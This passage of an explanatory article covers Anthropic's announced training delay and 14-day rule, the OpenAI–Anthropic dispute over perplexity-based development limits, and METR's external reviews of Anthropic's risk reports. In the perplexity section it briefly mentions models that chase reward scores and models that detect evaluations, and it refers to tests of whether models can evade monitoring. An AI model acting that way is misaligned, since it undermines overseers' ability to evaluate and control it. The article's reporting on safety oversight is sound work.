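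Anthropic says it acted without such an accident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using any new leading model in research to build a better one, Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to security and safety, and that more than 100 others were to follow.

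The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* from Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. It also points out that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors, in a share prospectus filed on 26 October. The prospectus is good evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement in one carries legal penalties. It also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei presented it as part of a campaign for slower development. The exemption in the 14-day rule is a bigger weakness, because Anthropic may still use a new model for safety research during the wait and decides for itself what counts as safety research.

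Some staff want to go further. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports on Axios interviews with more than two dozen people who knew of discussions at the two companies. They described debates about keeping future models inside the laboratories or ending the training of more advanced ones. Neither company has decided to take either step. If one does, the interviews will help historians establish that staff had raised the idea beforehand.

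### Which number stands for the danger

A company that promises to stop at some point has to say how it will know it has reached that point. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. No developer would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

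A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37 percent if the logarithms are natural, as is usual. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or 47 percent. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know which ones.

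He defends the measure by arguing that benchmarks go out of date, while loss keeps falling and new abilities keep following it. He also thinks AI may soon discover better ways to train models, perhaps as early as 2027, and that progress in monitoring is unlikely to keep up. A limit on loss would apply however the improvement came about, whether through people or machines.

Eight days later, Altman and Brockman set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*: society should set evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and developers should pass each threshold only after showing they have sufficient safeguards. They said the September pause had been a real competitive setback and that they had not known whether rivals were following comparable standards. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

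Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. His main objection is that loss measures only the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, can make a model far more capable without changing the loss. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, which he compared with an index combining many tests of ability.

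| Model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan adds that companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. Anthropic's larger models also do better on its automated tests for bad behaviour. Its small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and its much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better. If size is the reason, a limit on the first stage of training could make models less safe. But Kaplan admits that newer models are better at noticing when they are being tested, which makes the scores harder to trust.

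Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity leaves out later training and doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that companies use different data. He also proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements. So the two scientists disagree less about the facts than about which part of development to watch. A limit on loss treats the model's raw intelligence as the danger. Kaplan would rather test finished models, check directly whether they can evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up AI research, and put outside auditors inside companies. He sees the danger mainly in what a finished model does, above all when it helps build the next one.

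The choice of measure also determines who falls under a rule. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, many of them far fewer. A law that judges danger by the size of the training run may therefore miss most of Anthropic's recent models, whatever they are able to do.

Losses are also hard to compare between companies because their tokens differ in length, and a longer token is harder to guess. A model with a loss of 0.9 on tokens that average five characters looks worse per token than one with a loss of 0.8 on tokens that average four, but it is better per character. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, avoided this problem by testing a Microsoft model with OpenAI's own data and tokens, and reported a loss of 0.819, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI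 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Few other companies could do that, because OpenAI's published figures come from its private code. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal also does not specify what the milestone is or who would verify it.

Each company's proposal fits its interests. OpenAI would be among the first to reach a limit of 0.70, which suggests that it is sincere, but a shared limit would also stop rivals from overtaking it at that point. Kaplan's list includes a measure that Anthropic had announced four days earlier, a waiting period before new models help build their successors. The proposed limit led Microsoft and Anthropic to publish figures within two weeks, but so far nobody has agreed to a limit.

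### An outside check on stated priorities

METR has gone from proposing the rules to checking whether companies follow them. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined a pilot version of Anthropic's risk reports. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment, reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

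In August 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers don't want, was low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) based this conclusion on claims that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less severe misalignment.

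Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) replied for METR on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

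If METR is right, there is an important difference between Anthropic's stated priority and its practice. The company describes safety as the result of its work, whereas METR attributes most of the present safety to a limit on the models' abilities, which the company is working to remove. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. It asked for no redactions, and METR says that none of its conclusions changed. The reviewers criticised a company that had inspected their text, which is a good sign of independence, but they could not check evidence that the report omitted.

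METR examined AI's contribution to Anthropic's research more closely and published the results on 5 November. It found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Amodei had called for the industry to slow down on 12 September, while METR was still working on the study. He can answer that one company cannot slow an industry and that only a law could make every developer comply. But Anthropic also told investors in the share prospectus that his call did not describe its own timetable, and a company's timetable determines its priorities.

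A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), deals with the thresholds. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had revised that threshold since its previous risk report. Because Anthropic sets and measures the threshold and can rewrite it, the threshold is a much weaker constraint than the one Barnes's team proposed in 2023.

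Readers can't fully judge METR's conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had influenced them most. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists what METR could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but said that the details would show competitors how to go faster. The worry is reasonable, though a company protecting a commercial secret would say the same thing. Amodei now wants federal law to give outside assessors the same access as employees, and in September Christiano joined the board committee that oversees OpenAI's safety decisions. Both arrangements would give people who share METR's concerns a place inside the companies, where they could see how the companies divide their chips as well as what they promise in their rules.
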